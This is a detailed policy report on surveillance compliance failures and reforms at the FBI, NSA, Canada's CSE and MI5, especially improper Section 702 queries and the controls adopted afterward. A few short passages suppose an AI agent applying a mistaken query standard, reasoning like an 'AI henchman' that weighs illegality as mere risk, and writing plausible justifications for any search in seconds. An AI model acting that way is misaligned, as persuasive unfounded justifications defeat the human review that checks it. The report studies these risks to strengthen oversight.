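The FBI had also delivered raw Section 702 data to a body outside the federal government whose staff the bureau did not directly supervise. The court worried about the bureau's "apparent disregard of minimization rules" and about whether it had made similar disclosures that nobody had reported.

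In December 2016, the government promised the court an explanation of FBI systems that seemed to keep raw data indefinitely. Almost four months later, it had not delivered one. Another judge of the court had already ruled, in May 2016, that FBI staff who design storage systems are as bound by the minimization rules as an agent carrying out a physical search.

### Canada's unmasked metadata

Canada's counterpart to the NSA, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), shares metadata with agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Metadata is information about a message, such as a phone number or network address, but not its content. CSE must make Canadians' identities unrecognizable before it shares any metadata.

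In late 2013 CSE discovered that it had not been doing this properly for certain types of metadata. It told the defence minister and its watchdog, the CSE Commissioner, and stopped sharing the affected data in early 2014, according to Global News' *Watchdog says electronic spy agency shared info about Canadians*. The public found out on January 28, 2016, from a Commissioner's report that a federal election had delayed by six months.

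The Commissioner, a retired judge, Jean-Pierre Plouffe, found that CSE had broken both the law that governs it and the Privacy Act. His office called this the first such finding in its almost 20-year history (Office of the CSE Commissioner, 2016). Plouffe believed that the breach was unintentional but that CSE had failed to act with due diligence. The office's statement, *Commissioner Plouffe's report is tabled in Parliament* (2016), gives no start date for the fault.

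The minister blamed "technical deficiencies in CSE systems". Lux Ex Umbra's *CSE Commissioner* (2016) reasoned that the deficiencies must be quite fundamental, since CSE still had not fixed them more than two years after finding them.

CSE handled its discovery better than the NSA had handled the banned upstream queries. It told its overseers and kept the sharing suspended while it looked for a fix. But suspending the transfers did not affect the metadata its allies already had. CSE's *Sharing metadata with the Five Eyes cryptologic community* describes a later framework in which allies get access through a predefined query that CSE checks against its legal and policy requirements. If the underlying data stays with CSE, a masking error should at least be easier to correct.

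### MI5 and the language of risk

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, was much slower to tell its overseers. It used what the Investigatory Powers Tribunal calls only its "technology environment" to store and analyze data obtained under warrants. An internal document of November 18, 2014 reported that MI5 was keeping a vast amount of data it did not need and had not linked some of its data to a searchable record. Eight days later, an outside commissioner inspected MI5 and concluded that its compliance was good. The Tribunal accepted that MI5 had answered the commissioner's inquiries properly, but dated the serious failings from late 2014.

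In January 2016 an MI5 compliance team found that data might be sitting in "ungoverned spaces". MI5 later conceded that it should have notified its oversight body that year. It took until 2019:

- **December 2016:** The Home Office, the ministry responsible for MI5, told the Home Secretary that MI5 had reported a "red" risk of breaking the law on handling information. Home Office officials never established which legal duties were in question.
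- **May and July 2018:** MI5 assured the Home Office that it would be ready to comply fully with the new Investigatory Powers Act.
- **October 2018:** An MI5 committee paper rated legal compliance risks red. Two weeks later MI5 told the Home Office that the risk had fallen to amber, so it no longer needed to brief the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who oversees surveillance.
- **January 2019:** A committee of MI5's board decided on January 24 to tell the Commissioner. On January 31, MI5 wrote to him that implementing the Act had "helped strengthen our culture of legal compliance".
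- **February 2019:** MI5 finally briefed him on February 27.

The Commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, sent inspectors in March and ruled on April 5 that MI5 had undoubtedly held data unlawfully. The Home Secretary had received clear advice about the problem only nine days earlier.

The Tribunal found no evidence that MI5 officers had tried to hide anything, and called the board's delay "a serious misjudgement". It also criticized Home Office officials for treating a "red" risk as something that might go wrong in the future, when MI5 was already breaking the law. The Tribunal quoted a 2020 ruling in which a Canadian judge criticized that country's domestic intelligence service for classing plainly illegal acts as "high legal risk". Once managers had called an illegal act a risk, they could weigh it against the benefits of an operation and accept it. The people in the Canadian case reasoned very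 much as O'Keefe and colleagues expect an "AI henchman" to reason.

The failure to delete data also undermined the warrants. A British minister may approve a warrant only if satisfied that proper safeguards will protect the resulting data. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal therefore held that warrants issued without those safeguards between late 2014 and April 5, 2019 were unlawful, and that the Home Secretary had acted irrationally by not asking about the scale of the problem. American law is less strict because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court judges whether the program is reasonable as a whole. In 2017 the court approved the agencies' procedures despite the purge failures it had just described.

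By October 2019, Fulford was confident that MI5 now met the required standards, although it had only begun to delete the old data.

### What is public about deletion now

The Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) jointly assess Section 702 compliance every six months, but the public sees the results years later. The 29th assessment, released in July 2025, covers June to November 2022 and credits all four agencies with "a focused and concerted effort" to follow the rules (ODNI, 2025). The previous two, released that January, reach the same conclusion (ODNI, 2025). ODNI's announcements discuss FBI searches and, in January, low targeting error rates, but do not mention purges or age-off.

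ODNI also shortened the 29th assessment to focus on trends rather than individual incidents. That makes it easier to read, but incident counts are a poor measure of how well deletion works. A faulty script may count as one incident no matter how many messages it misses, and a low count could mean that purges are working or that nobody has tested them.

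## 2017 to 2023: FBI queries across mixed databases

The NSA's banned queries came partly from tools that searched upstream data unless the analyst opted out. The FBI's main search system had a similar default, and staff used it for ordinary police work as well as for finding spies and terrorists.

### How a background check became a surveillance query

Until June 29, 2021, the FBI's search system covered raw FISA data by default, including Section 702 messages. If an agent heard that a man had bought chemicals that bombmakers use and typed in his name to find out what the bureau already knew about him, she would search that data too unless she changed the default.

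If she forgot to exclude that data, her background check was also a U.S.-person query, and it probably violated the query standard. The purchase justifies searching the FBI's case files, but it doesn't suggest that the man has been writing to a foreign intelligence target. In April 2022 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court listed a real check on someone with such chemicals among the FBI's improper queries. Others concerned someone suspected of buying a device that makes a rifle fully automatic, and people who had posted violent racist material online. The FBI described these as routine "baseline checks".

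The agent breaks the rule when she runs the search, even if she never opens a message. She may not have meant to search FISA data, and the FBI told the court that the default setting had caused a number of accidental searches. But many users did mean to search it. Until the end of 2021, users also had little detailed guidance that the facts justifying a search had to point to FISA data in particular, rather than to the FBI's records in general.

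The system also had a field for whether the user was looking only for evidence of a crime, and the default was "no." Since 2018 the FBI has needed a court order to read Section 702 messages found by a U.S.-person query if the query was not designed to find foreign intelligence and was part of an open criminal investigation unrelated to national security. The only exception is for threats of death or serious injury. An agent who left the default unchanged could unintentionally keep the system from detecting that she needed an order.

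Batch queries multiplied these mistakes. If the agent searches for all 5,000 customers on a chemical supplier's list, each search must separately meet the query standard. If being on the list is not a good enough reason, she has run 5,000 improper queries, perhaps without thinking about any individual customer.

### The 2018 ruling and the appeal

In March 2017 the FBI searched for more than 70,000 identifiers associated with people who had access to its facilities, many of them presumably employees. On October 18, 2018, Judge James Boasberg of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ruled on that year's Section 702 procedures. He approved most aspects of the program, as ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2018 FISA Section 702 Certifications* reports, but he found two faults in the FBI's rules for searching the data.

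One fault was that the FBI recorded all its query terms without marking which ones belonged to Americans, although Congress had just required the agencies to record every U.S.-person query term. According to *Summary* (Benger, Chertoff and colleagues, 2019), the government argued that the statute did not say the records had to be separate, and that Congress had excused the FBI from counting these queries in public statistics. Boasberg answered that the records had a separate purpose, to help overseers, and that a list mixing everyone's terms together did not serve it.

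The government also warned that agents would waste time finding out whether people were Americans, or would guess and fill the records with unreliable labels. Boasberg thought the statute did not allow him to weigh such drawbacks. The labels did turn out to be unreliable.

The other fault was that FBI staff did not have to write down why a search met the standard. According to Benger and colleagues, Boasberg saw signs that staff misunderstood the standard or were indifferent to it, which worried him more than a few careless searches would have. The FBI's policy was to search Section 702 data routinely and as much as possible, which made a misunderstanding more harmful. Late reports of violations also suggested to him that the FBI and the Justice Department lawyers who checked its work might not agree on what the standard meant. He held that the FBI's procedures violated both FISA and the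 Fourth Amendment because they created a "serious risk of unwarranted intrusion" into Americans' private messages.

Boasberg recommended a remedy that the court's outside advisers had proposed. Before reading any messages that a U.S.-person query found, FBI staff would have to write down why they had expected the query to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. They could still run the query without a written reason.

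The government appealed. In July 2019 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears appeals from the surveillance court, agreed that the FBI had to record which terms belonged to Americans. It did not decide whether the law also required written reasons, though it saw potential benefits in them. The government then added both requirements to the FBI's procedures, and Boasberg approved them on September 4, 2019, according to an online archive at Georgetown Law.

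The appeal had left the FBI's old practices in place for months. emptywheel's *The Latest Stinky 702 Opinion Bodes Poorly for the Next One* (2020) points out that improper searches continued during that time, including searches to vet possible informants and at least one mass query of 16,000 people that produced seven leads. The legality of a search depends on what the analyst knew before running it, even if the leads were worth having. An analyst who expects a few unknown people on a list of 16,000 to be of interest does not have specific facts about the rest.

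### Written reasons from a menu

The court approved the program again in December 2019, relying on the new requirement for written reasons. The FBI met this requirement mainly by letting staff pick a reason from a menu of broad categories. Staff could do this without knowing any facts about the person they were searching for, so the menu defeated much of the requirement's purpose.

In November 2020 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found that the FBI's misuse of the standard was "more pervasive than was previously believed". But it called the circumstances "unique" and let its earlier approval of the procedures stand. Most of the improper queries it knew about came from before the FBI's system changes and training, and the pandemic had kept Justice Department reviewers from checking whether those changes had worked. In 2018 the court had refused to assume that new training would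 solve the problem before anyone could measure the results, but in 2020 the lack of results worked in the FBI's favor.

The record of Americans' search terms was also less useful than Boasberg had hoped, because it depended on users to label each term correctly. The procedures told them to presume that anyone in the United States was a U.S. person unless they had specific information to the contrary. Some did the opposite:

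- One user ran 360 queries in support of criminal cases and labeled every term as non-American or "other", because he or she did not know the people's citizenship.
- Another recorded 265 queries between May 2020 and February 2021 as not involving Americans. He told reviewers that he always did this, even for local businesses and mosques.
- Two batch jobs containing about 68,183 terms went into the log as exclusively non-American, although many of the terms belonged to known or presumed Americans.

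Another FBI system could not record U.S.-person queries or the reasons for them. The bureau told users to record both on a separate SharePoint site, but they often did not. The FBI finished removing the Section 702 data from that system by March 2022.

### Homicide victims and people arrested at protests

Reviewers at the Justice Department's National Security Division kept finding searches that they considered improper but the FBI, sometimes at management level, insisted were lawful. In an order on September 2, 2021, the court questioned whether written reasons could help much while the division and the FBI disagreed about what the standard required. Many of the order's examples were searches of data collected under other parts of FISA, but the government had told the court that essentially the same standard applied to that data and Section 702 data.

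Between late 2016 and early 2020, FBI staff searched for people named in local police homicide reports, including victims, their relatives, witnesses and suspects. The Justice Department found that the FBI had no reasonable basis to expect the searches to return foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The FBI defended the searches for victims, arguing that the homicide alone made them likely to return evidence of a crime.

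In June 2020 the FBI ran searches on 133 people arrested "in connection with civil unrest and protests" between about May 30 and June 18, after the police killing of George Floyd. The staff who ran the searches wanted to know whether the bureau had any damaging counterterrorism information on these people, but knew of no specific link between any of them and terrorism. The FBI made a similar argument to the Justice Department in this case, saying that an arrest was reason enough to expect the searches to find evidence of a crime. It also pointed to information about a possible foreign connection with the protests, but the staff had not relied on that information when they ran the searches.

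The FBI confused evidence that exists somewhere with evidence likely to be in the Section 702 collection. Police had arrested these people in American cities, and the emails of a foreigner under surveillance for intelligence would contain hardly anything about a typical arrest. If an arrest were enough to meet the standard, the FBI could search for anyone the police had ever arrested. In December 2021 the Justice Department gave the FBI written guidance that used the protest searches as an example of what not to do.

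An AI agent trained on the FBI's interpretation of the query standard would also have searched for the homicide victims, and it might have justified the searches more persuasively than the human analysts did. To comply with the standard, it would have needed the Justice Department's interpretation, which differed from the FBI's for years.

The FBI also searched for people it hoped to use as informants. Over five days in June 2020, an analyst ran 656 queries to look for damaging information about possible informants, with no reason to suspect that any existed. That month the FBI also ran queries on at least 790 defense contractors with security clearances, whose cooperation it might have wanted. Vetting an informant is sensible, but it does not by itself justify searching intercepted messages under the query standard.

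### January 6 suspects

After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, FBI staff searched for people they suspected of taking part. One analyst ran 13 queries to see whether suspects had foreign ties. She said she had put "thousands of names" through FBI systems during the investigation and did not remember why she had searched raw FISA data for these 13. An officer who searched twice for a man under investigation for assaulting a federal officer could not recall his reason either. Colleagues said the FBI regarded the whole situation as a national security threat at the time.

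The largest of these searches consisted of three batch queries. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the court's opinion for a total of 23,132 queries using U.S.-person terms. The analyst was looking for foreign influence but had no sign that the terms were connected to any. Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023) reported that nobody opened any raw Section 702 messages as a result.

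Some much smaller searches were more intrusive. On January 17, 2021, an analyst searched for someone thought to have been at the Capitol, read an email that the query found, and decided it was irrelevant. On June 11, FBI staff searched for the subject of an open criminal investigation and looked at the messages the search returned without the court order the law required. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, they did not use what they found. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of harm, since one query that leads someone to read a private email can do more damage than 23,132 that nobody follows up.

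### The donors

An FBI analyst ran a batch query for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but the Justice Department found that only eight identifiers in the batch had strong enough ties to foreign influence to meet the standard for a query.

Taking 19,000 as the size of the batch, the justified share was:

- 8 ÷ 19,000 = 0.00042, or about 0.04 percent.
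- That is one donor in 2,375.
- The other 18,992, or 99.96 percent, should not have been in the search.

The true share may be slightly lower, because there were more than 19,000 donors, some of whom may have had more than one identifier. A lawful search would have included only eight terms. Even if the analyst's suspicion about the campaign was correct, the search that was run was unlawful, because trying to influence a campaign does not give a foreign government ties to everyone who donates to it.

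An AI agent might have a real advantage over a human analyst in this kind of work. Checking each of 19,000 people for a foreign connection before searching for any of them would take a person weeks, so it is tempting to upload the whole list without checking. An agent could perhaps do the checking in an afternoon. It would still have to understand that the standard applied to each donor separately, which the Justice Department thought it necessary to spell out in its December 2021 guidance.

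The court did not name the candidate. McBrien (2023), who reported on the opinion when the government released it in May 2023, wrote that the candidate lost.

### What the 278,000 figure counts

The most quoted number from the April 2022 opinion, more than 278,000 improper queries, began with an audit by the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing. The FBI had set up the office in 2020 on the Attorney General's orders. In 2021 the office examined more than 2,000 queries of raw FISA data that staff had run between April 1, 2020, and March 31, 2021. After an initial review of the findings, the Justice Department judged 286 of those queries improper, at most about one in seven. The government reported the larger number after a further examination.

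The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court noted the volume of improper batch queries, which probably explain most of the jump. When a reviewer finds one bad query in a batch of thousands, the others may well be improper for the same reason. The 278,000 queries therefore came from fewer than 278,000 separate decisions to break the rules, and they may have involved fewer than 278,000 people.

The total of 278,000 covers improper queries of raw data collected under all of FISA, including surveillance of individuals under separate court orders, although McBrien wrote that the FBI had improperly used the Section 702 database that many times. Lawfare's *FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* counts the donors among the 278,000, but the opinion does not. Some of the queries that auditors found did concern protesters and January 6 suspects.

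The 278,000 figure is also hard to turn into an error rate. The FBI reported more than two million U.S.-person queries of Section 702 data from December 2020 to February 2021 alone, but dividing 278,000 by that number would compare two different sets of searches. The audit's one-in-seven result has a clearer basis. However, the public version of the opinion does not explain how the auditors chose the queries, so the result may not hold for the FBI as a whole.

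### Why the court approved the program again

Judge Rudolph Contreras, who wrote the April 2022 opinion, had no serious objection to the FBI's rules as written but doubted that the FBI would follow them. By then the bureau had reversed the default, replaced the menu with a box for case-specific reasons and begun new training, and Contreras thought these changes should reduce violations. He approved the procedures but warned that if the changes did not help enough, the court might have to "substantially limit" how many FBI staff could access unminimized Section 702 data. Lawfare considered this threat the most notable part of the opinion.

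The court approved the procedures again in April 2023, when it saw signs that the FBI was applying the standard better. ODNI traces the improvement to efforts that began in the summer of 2021.

From 2019 onward, each of the court's approvals depended partly on a change too recent to have been fully tested. The court could have restricted access until it saw results, as Judge Walton did with the NSA's telephone records in 2009. Instead, the FBI kept its access while its fixes failed, and some of the largest improper searches came after the court approved the requirement for written reasons.

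The April 2023 opinion also described searches for elected officials. In June 2022 an analyst searched Section 702 data for the surnames of a US senator and a state senator after learning that a foreign intelligence service was targeting them. The Justice Department found that the queries did not meet the standard. Their purpose was plainly legitimate, but a surname alone was too broad a search term. In October 2022 an FBI employee searched for a state judge who had complained to the bureau about alleged civil rights violations by a police chief. A complaint about local police gives no obvious reason to search foreign intelligence data, so this query is harder to explain.

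### Mistakes and political targets

The default setting led people to search FISA data without meaning to, and nobody has published a count of these searches. Staff misread the standard when they searched for homicide victims and protesters and when they vetted informants. They usually intended to make these searches, and the FBI often defended the results. The size of a batch did not cause an error by itself, but it meant that one analyst's poor judgment about a campaign led to nearly 19,000 improper queries.

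Personal misuse seems to have been rare. Boasberg's 2018 opinion mentioned a contract linguist who had searched for himself, other FBI employees and relatives. The searches for protesters, January 6 suspects and donors do not appear to have been made for personal reasons, although two people could not remember why they had searched for January 6 suspects.

The FBI says most of the errors were misunderstandings, and the evidence mostly supports this. Somebody using the system for political spying would be unlikely to search for homicide victims or visitors to a military facility, and the searches included both racial justice protesters and supporters of Donald Trump who had stormed the Capitol. Senior officials told reporters in May 2023 that the bureau had made significant changes since the court wrote its 2022 opinion.

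Critics answer that the FBI too often searched for politically exposed people. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, lists searches for protesters across the political spectrum, campaign donors, members of Congress and a congressional chief of staff. *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Misused FISA Section 702* (2023), from the privacy group EPIC, stresses the court's finding of a "pattern of conducting broad, suspicionless queries". The Cato Institute considered the donor search the most outrageous, and compared the January 6 searches to the FBI's investigation of Trump's 2016 campaign, which a special counsel later found had no legitimate basis.

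These lists cannot show that FBI staff picked people for their politics. The court described only some of the violations, and critics quote the most alarming ones, so nobody outside the government can tell whether protesters and politicians made up a large share of the whole. But the critics do not need to prove a political motive, because under the FBI's reading of the standard, an arrest at a protest was enough to justify a search. The same reading would have allowed searches on anyone arrested at the next protest. FBI managers were still defending it in May 2021, nearly a year after the searches, even though the Justice Department had told them it was wrong.

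## 2021 to 2024: new default settings, written justifications and approvals

Between June 2021 and September 2023 the FBI changed almost every step of a Section 702 search. The fullest account is *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), which the DOJ Office of the Inspector General wrote on Congress's orders.

| Date | What changed for FBI staff |
|---|---|
| June and August 2021 | Searches leave out Section 702 data unless the user opts in. |
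| June 2021 | An FBI attorney must approve any batch of 100 or more queries. |
| Fall 2021 | Users must write their own reason for a U.S.-person query before they read the messages it finds. |
| March 2022 | Queries about politicians, journalists and religious groups need special approval. |
| 2022 | Users must complete training every year to keep their access. |
| June 2023 | Negligent queries bring escalating penalties. |
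| September 2023 | Users must write the reason before they run the query, and an attorney must approve every batch. |

In April 2024 Congress wrote most of these rules into the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), which renewed Section 702 for two years. Improper queries fell over the same period, but several changes took effect in the same month, so it is hard to tell how much each one helped.

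### What the 93 percent drop can prove

The FBI had originally included Section 702 data in searches by default so that nobody would miss a sign of an attack. It reversed the default in June 2021 in the Data Integration and Visualization System (DIVS), which searched many databases at once, and in August in its main system for Section 702 data. Users could now miss information if they forgot to opt in, so the FBI added a reminder for those who had not.

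FBI staff ran 3,171,012 U.S.-person queries in the first half of 2021 and 223,041 in the second, a drop of 93 percent. But according to a footnote in the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 2026 report, almost all of the first figure came from several large batches run by one user, who was looking for possible American victims of a Russian cyber threat to critical infrastructure. That user presumably meant to search Section 702 data, so a different default would not have prevented the batches. The rule on attorney approval for large batches also took effect in June 2021.

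The footnote does not say what share "almost entirely" means, and the answer matters a great deal:

- If the batches made up 90 percent of the first-half total, everyone else ran about 317,000 queries, and the later figure is a drop of 30 percent.
- If they made up 93 percent, everyone else ran about 222,000, and there was no drop at all.
- If they made up 95 percent, everyone else ran about 159,000, and queries rose by about 41 percent.

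The totals therefore can't show that the new default reduced ordinary searching. In April 2022 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court compared the three months after the change with a three-month period earlier in 2021 and called the new default the "only apparent explanation" for the decline. The end of one unusually large cyber investigation is probably a better explanation for most of the drop.

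The default very likely reduced accidental queries, though, because searching Section 702 data now takes a deliberate step. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the change eliminated most of these queries, but nobody has published a count of accidental queries before and after the change.

The FBI changed its two systems about two months apart. A better test would have compared monthly search counts for each system, leaving out the very large batches, to see whether searches fell in DIVS first.

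### Fewer batches and fewer bad ones

Reviewers found tens of thousands of noncompliant queries in batches run from 2019 through 2021. Starting in September 2023, an attorney had to approve every batch, and reviewers found two noncompliant queries between then and the inspector general's report in October 2025.

Part of the explanation is that the FBI nearly stopped running batches. Attorneys approved 170 in the year from March 2022 through February 2023, but only 29 in the 21 months from September 2023 through May 2025. FBI witnesses attributed at least some of this decline to the approval rule. But another cause took effect at the same time, as had happened with the opt-in change. In September 2023, the same month it extended the rule, the FBI cut off access to FISA data through DIVS, which included the batch tool.

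Reviewers may also have used different rules for the two counts. Since one noncompliant term makes a whole batch noncompliant, a total of two suggests that either the batch was very small or reviewers counted only the terms that failed. If they counted every term in the earlier batches, comparing the two counts overstates the improvement.

Even so, the approved batches seem to have been much better. They contained 673 queries in the year to November 2024 and 3,486 in the following year. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reports only a few bad ones since September 2023, generally because the attorney and the user misunderstood each other about the design of the search.

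An attorney can stop the kind of mistake that produced the donor search. If she sees 19,000 names and one justification, she can ask what connects each donor to a foreign government before anyone runs the search. Under the original threshold of 100, a user could have avoided this review by splitting a list of 500 names into six smaller batches. Nobody seems to have reported this happening, and the 2023 rule closed the gap.

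### Writing the reason first

In 2021 the FBI replaced its menu of stock reasons with written justifications, but users still wrote them after running the query and before reading the messages. They could see metadata, such as who had written to whom, without writing a justification. Some users also found ways to open the messages without entering one.

The order matters because someone who has seen that a name produces results can easily write a more confident reason than she had before the search. In September 2023 the FBI began requiring people to write the reason before seeing any results, which also ended the workarounds.

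Justice Department lawyers reviewed queries from only some field offices and found that the share failing the query standard fell from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022. The lawyers think the written reasons helped. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General agrees, but it did not try to separate the effect of the written reasons from that of the new default, the batch rule and better guidance, which all came within months of one another.

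Written reasons also help auditors, who may ask about a search weeks or months later, when the user no longer remembers it. The requirement covers only queries that the user marks as involving a U.S. person, but one mid-sized field office has required both written reasons and attorney approval for every Section 702 query since June 2023. Its attorneys said the work was manageable, and its agents liked the "top cover". Other witnesses thought the paperwork would heavily burden people who run hundreds of queries.

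### Politicians, journalists and religious groups

Since March 2022, the FBI's Deputy Director and a senior national security lawyer have had to approve queries about public officials, candidates, political organizations and the news media. An FBI attorney must approve queries about religious organizations and their prominent members. Justice Department leaders ordered these approvals after reviewers found several improper queries on sensitive subjects, including one about a member of Congress.

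Paul Abbate, the Deputy Director until January 2025, told the inspector general that he had refused several requests, either because of "optics" or because the FBI could get the information in a less intrusive way. Another witness remembered two or three refusals. The FBI keeps no record of refused requests, so nobody can check which ones Abbate stopped. His account suggests that a senior official can block a search that is lawful but unwise, which someone applying only the query standard could not do. The review can also take weeks or months.

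The software depends on the user to identify a sensitive query and enter the approval date. In the year after RISAA, one user correctly described seven queries on the approval form as media queries that needed the Deputy Director's approval. An FBI attorney approved the form without reminding the user to get that second approval. The user then ran all seven queries without it and did not mark them as sensitive in the search system.

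### Training and penalties

Before 2022, FBI staff had to retrain only when the procedures changed or after a compliance problem, and the Justice Department trained each field office about once every three years. Staff now take three online modules a year on the query standard, U.S.-person labels and the special approvals.

The June 2023 penalties distinguish negligence from worse conduct. After one negligent query, an employee loses access to FISA data until she has repeated all the training and had a session with an FBI attorney. After a second within 24 months, she must also attend a Justice Department review to see how its lawyers judge queries. She can lose her access or her job assignment after further incidents. Suspected reckless or intentional misconduct goes to the FBI's Inspection Division. RISAA led the FBI to add consequences for people who approve bad queries.

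Official accounts differ on how strict this is. The government's fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* says that anyone involved in a noncompliant query immediately loses access to raw FISA data while officials review the case. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that suspension was not automatic and that officials sometimes waived it for errors such as typos. These waivers seem sensible, but a public description of the penalties should mention them.

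The inspector general thinks the penalties have probably improved compliance but could not measure by how much. The penalties may also discourage lawful searches, since some FBI staff fear punishment for small mistakes.

### What Congress added in 2024

RISAA codified the opt-in default, the written reasons, the batch and sensitive-query approvals, the annual training and the penalties. Codification mattered because the FBI had adopted most of them as policy, which a later leadership could have reversed. The act also added several rules:

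- A supervisor or attorney must approve every U.S.-person query in advance, unless the search could help prevent death or serious injury.
- Political appointees may not take part in approving sensitive or batch queries.
- The FBI must promptly notify congressional leaders, and the member concerned, when it searches for a member of Congress. The Director can postpone this to protect an investigation.
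- The Justice Department must audit every query that the FBI identifies as a U.S.-person query.
- The FBI may not search Section 702 data solely for evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions.

The FBI has let only attorneys approve ordinary U.S.-person queries, although the act also allows supervisors to approve them. FBI leaders decided in 2025 to keep this policy for the time being, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General.

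The ban on crime-only queries replaced the court-order rule of 2018, which had failed. By September 2023 the FBI had never asked for an order, though the government had reported several cases in which the FBI should have. The surveillance court did not believe the FBI's 2021 claim that it had run no crime-only U.S.-person queries over a three-month period.

Staff may still run such a query to counter a threat of death or serious injury, or to find material that the government must preserve or hand over in a court case. The Congressional Research Service noticed that one of the act's headings refers only to U.S.-person queries, but the text beneath it is not limited to them. The FBI applies the ban to everyone's data.

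If a user selects "evidence of a crime only" as the purpose, the software blocks the search. If an attorney approves an exception, technical staff run the query and pass on the results. This protects well against honest mistakes, but an investigator can get past it by claiming a foreign intelligence purpose. If the search is for an American, an attorney then has to notice the problem.

### Which controls stop an error

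The default setting is the most dependable of these controls for preventing accidental searches, because it works even when the user forgets the rules. Attorney approval can stop a user who opts in for a bad reason, but only if the user asks for approval and the attorney understands the standard. The software requires the approver's name and the date, but reviewers found 49 U.S.-person queries in the first year after RISAA that met the query standard but lacked the required approval.

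Written justifications and training make users think, so they help most with people who are willing to follow the rules but are careless or confused. Logs and audits can only deter or correct the next bad search.

Approval also comes before the user types the search, so the search that is run can differ from the one that was approved. Most of the U.S.-person queries that failed the standard after RISAA did so because the user misspelled an approved term or left out a limit the attorney had approved. The FBI could avoid many of these errors if its software copied the approved search from the form.

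An AI agent would seldom misspell a term, but it could write a plausible reason for almost any search in seconds. The effort of writing a reason makes a person reconsider the search. Writing one would take the agent no effort, so an attorney would have to check the facts behind the reason more carefully.

### Judges or FBI lawyers

All of these approvals take place inside the FBI. In September 2023 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board split three to two over whether that was enough. The majority recommended that Congress require the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve U.S.-person query terms. The two dissenters, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, wanted stronger controls within the executive branch instead. In RISAA, Congress took an approach closer to the dissenters'. Williams was the Board's only remaining member when its staff published the 2026 report, in which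 they judged that the reforms were working.

Supporters of a warrant requirement argue that the government collects these messages without a warrant because its targets are foreigners abroad. They say an agent who then searches the collection for an American can read that person's messages without the court order needed to target the person directly. Opponents reply that the government already holds the messages lawfully, and that a warrant rule could force it to "turn a blind eye" to a threat in its own files. Christopher Wray, then the FBI Director, added that agents usually run these queries early in an investigation, before they have enough evidence to show probable cause.

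Wray's point is strongest for searches that protect the American being searched for. The FBI may search for a company's addresses because foreign hackers might have broken into its network, and it may have little evidence when it does. Speed also matters. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, in 2023 the FBI disrupted a potentially imminent attack on American infrastructure less than a month after it first identified the suspect and searched for him. But Congress could exempt emergencies, as it did in the approval rule, and let companies consent to searches done on their behalf. It could also have judges apply the existing query standard instead of probable cause.

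The courts have partly agreed with the critics. A federal appeals court held that searching stored Section 702 data is a separate Fourth Amendment event that must itself be reasonable. In February 2025 a district court in New York went further, ruling that searching that data for an American's communications presumptively requires a warrant. The Congressional Research Service explains that the judge still allowed the evidence because the agents had reasonably believed they were acting lawfully. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ watchdog to review FBI data retrieval uses under contested spying authority* (2025) reported the ruling and intelligence officials' objection that warrants would slow investigations.

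The FBI's record is a good argument for outside review. For months or years, its managers defended the searches for homicide victims and arrested protesters, so an FBI attorney who shared their reading of the standard would probably have approved them, though a judge probably would not have. Justice Department lawyers have read the standard more strictly, but they audit queries only after the search.

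RISAA's ban on political appointees protects the approver's independence only to a limited extent, because the FBI counts only its Director as a political appointee. Dan Bongino, who became Deputy Director in March 2025, had not been a career FBI employee, but the bureau appointed him to a career position. The ban therefore did not prevent him from approving searches for politicians and journalists.

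A warrant requirement would share some weaknesses of attorney approval, since a judge would also depend on the agent's account of the facts and label for the search term. It could also go unused, as the 2018 court-order rule did, if it depended on staff to recognize when it applied. To make a warrant rule work, the FBI would need software that blocked the query, or at least its results, until the judge had ruled.

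The workload is a weaker objection than it used to be. The FBI used 119,383 U.S.-person query terms in 2022, which would have meant 327 applications a day if each term had required one. By 2025 the total was 7,413, or about 20 a day, and exemptions for emergencies and consent would reduce it further. The White House nevertheless wanted Congress to renew Section 702 without changes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (March 2026).

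## 2024 to 2026: audits of every recorded U.S.-person query

According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, three people now review each FBI search of Section 702 data for an American. An attorney approves the search beforehand, and an FBI auditor and a lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division check the record of it afterward. Before RISAA, reviewers examined samples of these searches. The full audit gives the best error rates so far for the FBI's U.S.-person queries, provided that staff correctly labeled them as U.S.-person queries.

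### How the audit works

Suppose an agent searches for the Ohio supplier's email address. The FBI's auditors collect the week's records and compare her search with the approval form. They check whether the approver had the authority to sign off, and whether the agent typed the approved address and applied any approved limit, such as searching only one case file. They also decide whether the search met each part of the query standard. If something is missing, they email the agent and copy an FBI attorney.

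The Justice Department's lawyers also work from weekly logs that the FBI sends them, because they have no direct access to its search systems. They make their own legal judgment on each query and report violations to the surveillance court and Congress. But they often get supporting records from the FBI's auditors, and they read the auditors' worksheet before questioning an agent. This saves the agent from answering the same questions twice, but it also means the lawyers may know what the auditors concluded.

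Two separate reviews of the same queries could show how often trained reviewers disagree about the standard. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General decided that this comparison was impractical, partly because each office's findings can affect the other's. The FBI's auditors also keep their results in a continually updated spreadsheet and have issued no final report on this audit. A comparison would still be useful, because the two offices' counts differed in the audit that led to the 278,000 figure. The FBI's auditors found that 82 percent of 2,159 queries met the standard, which leaves about 390 failures, while the Justice Department's initial review found 286.

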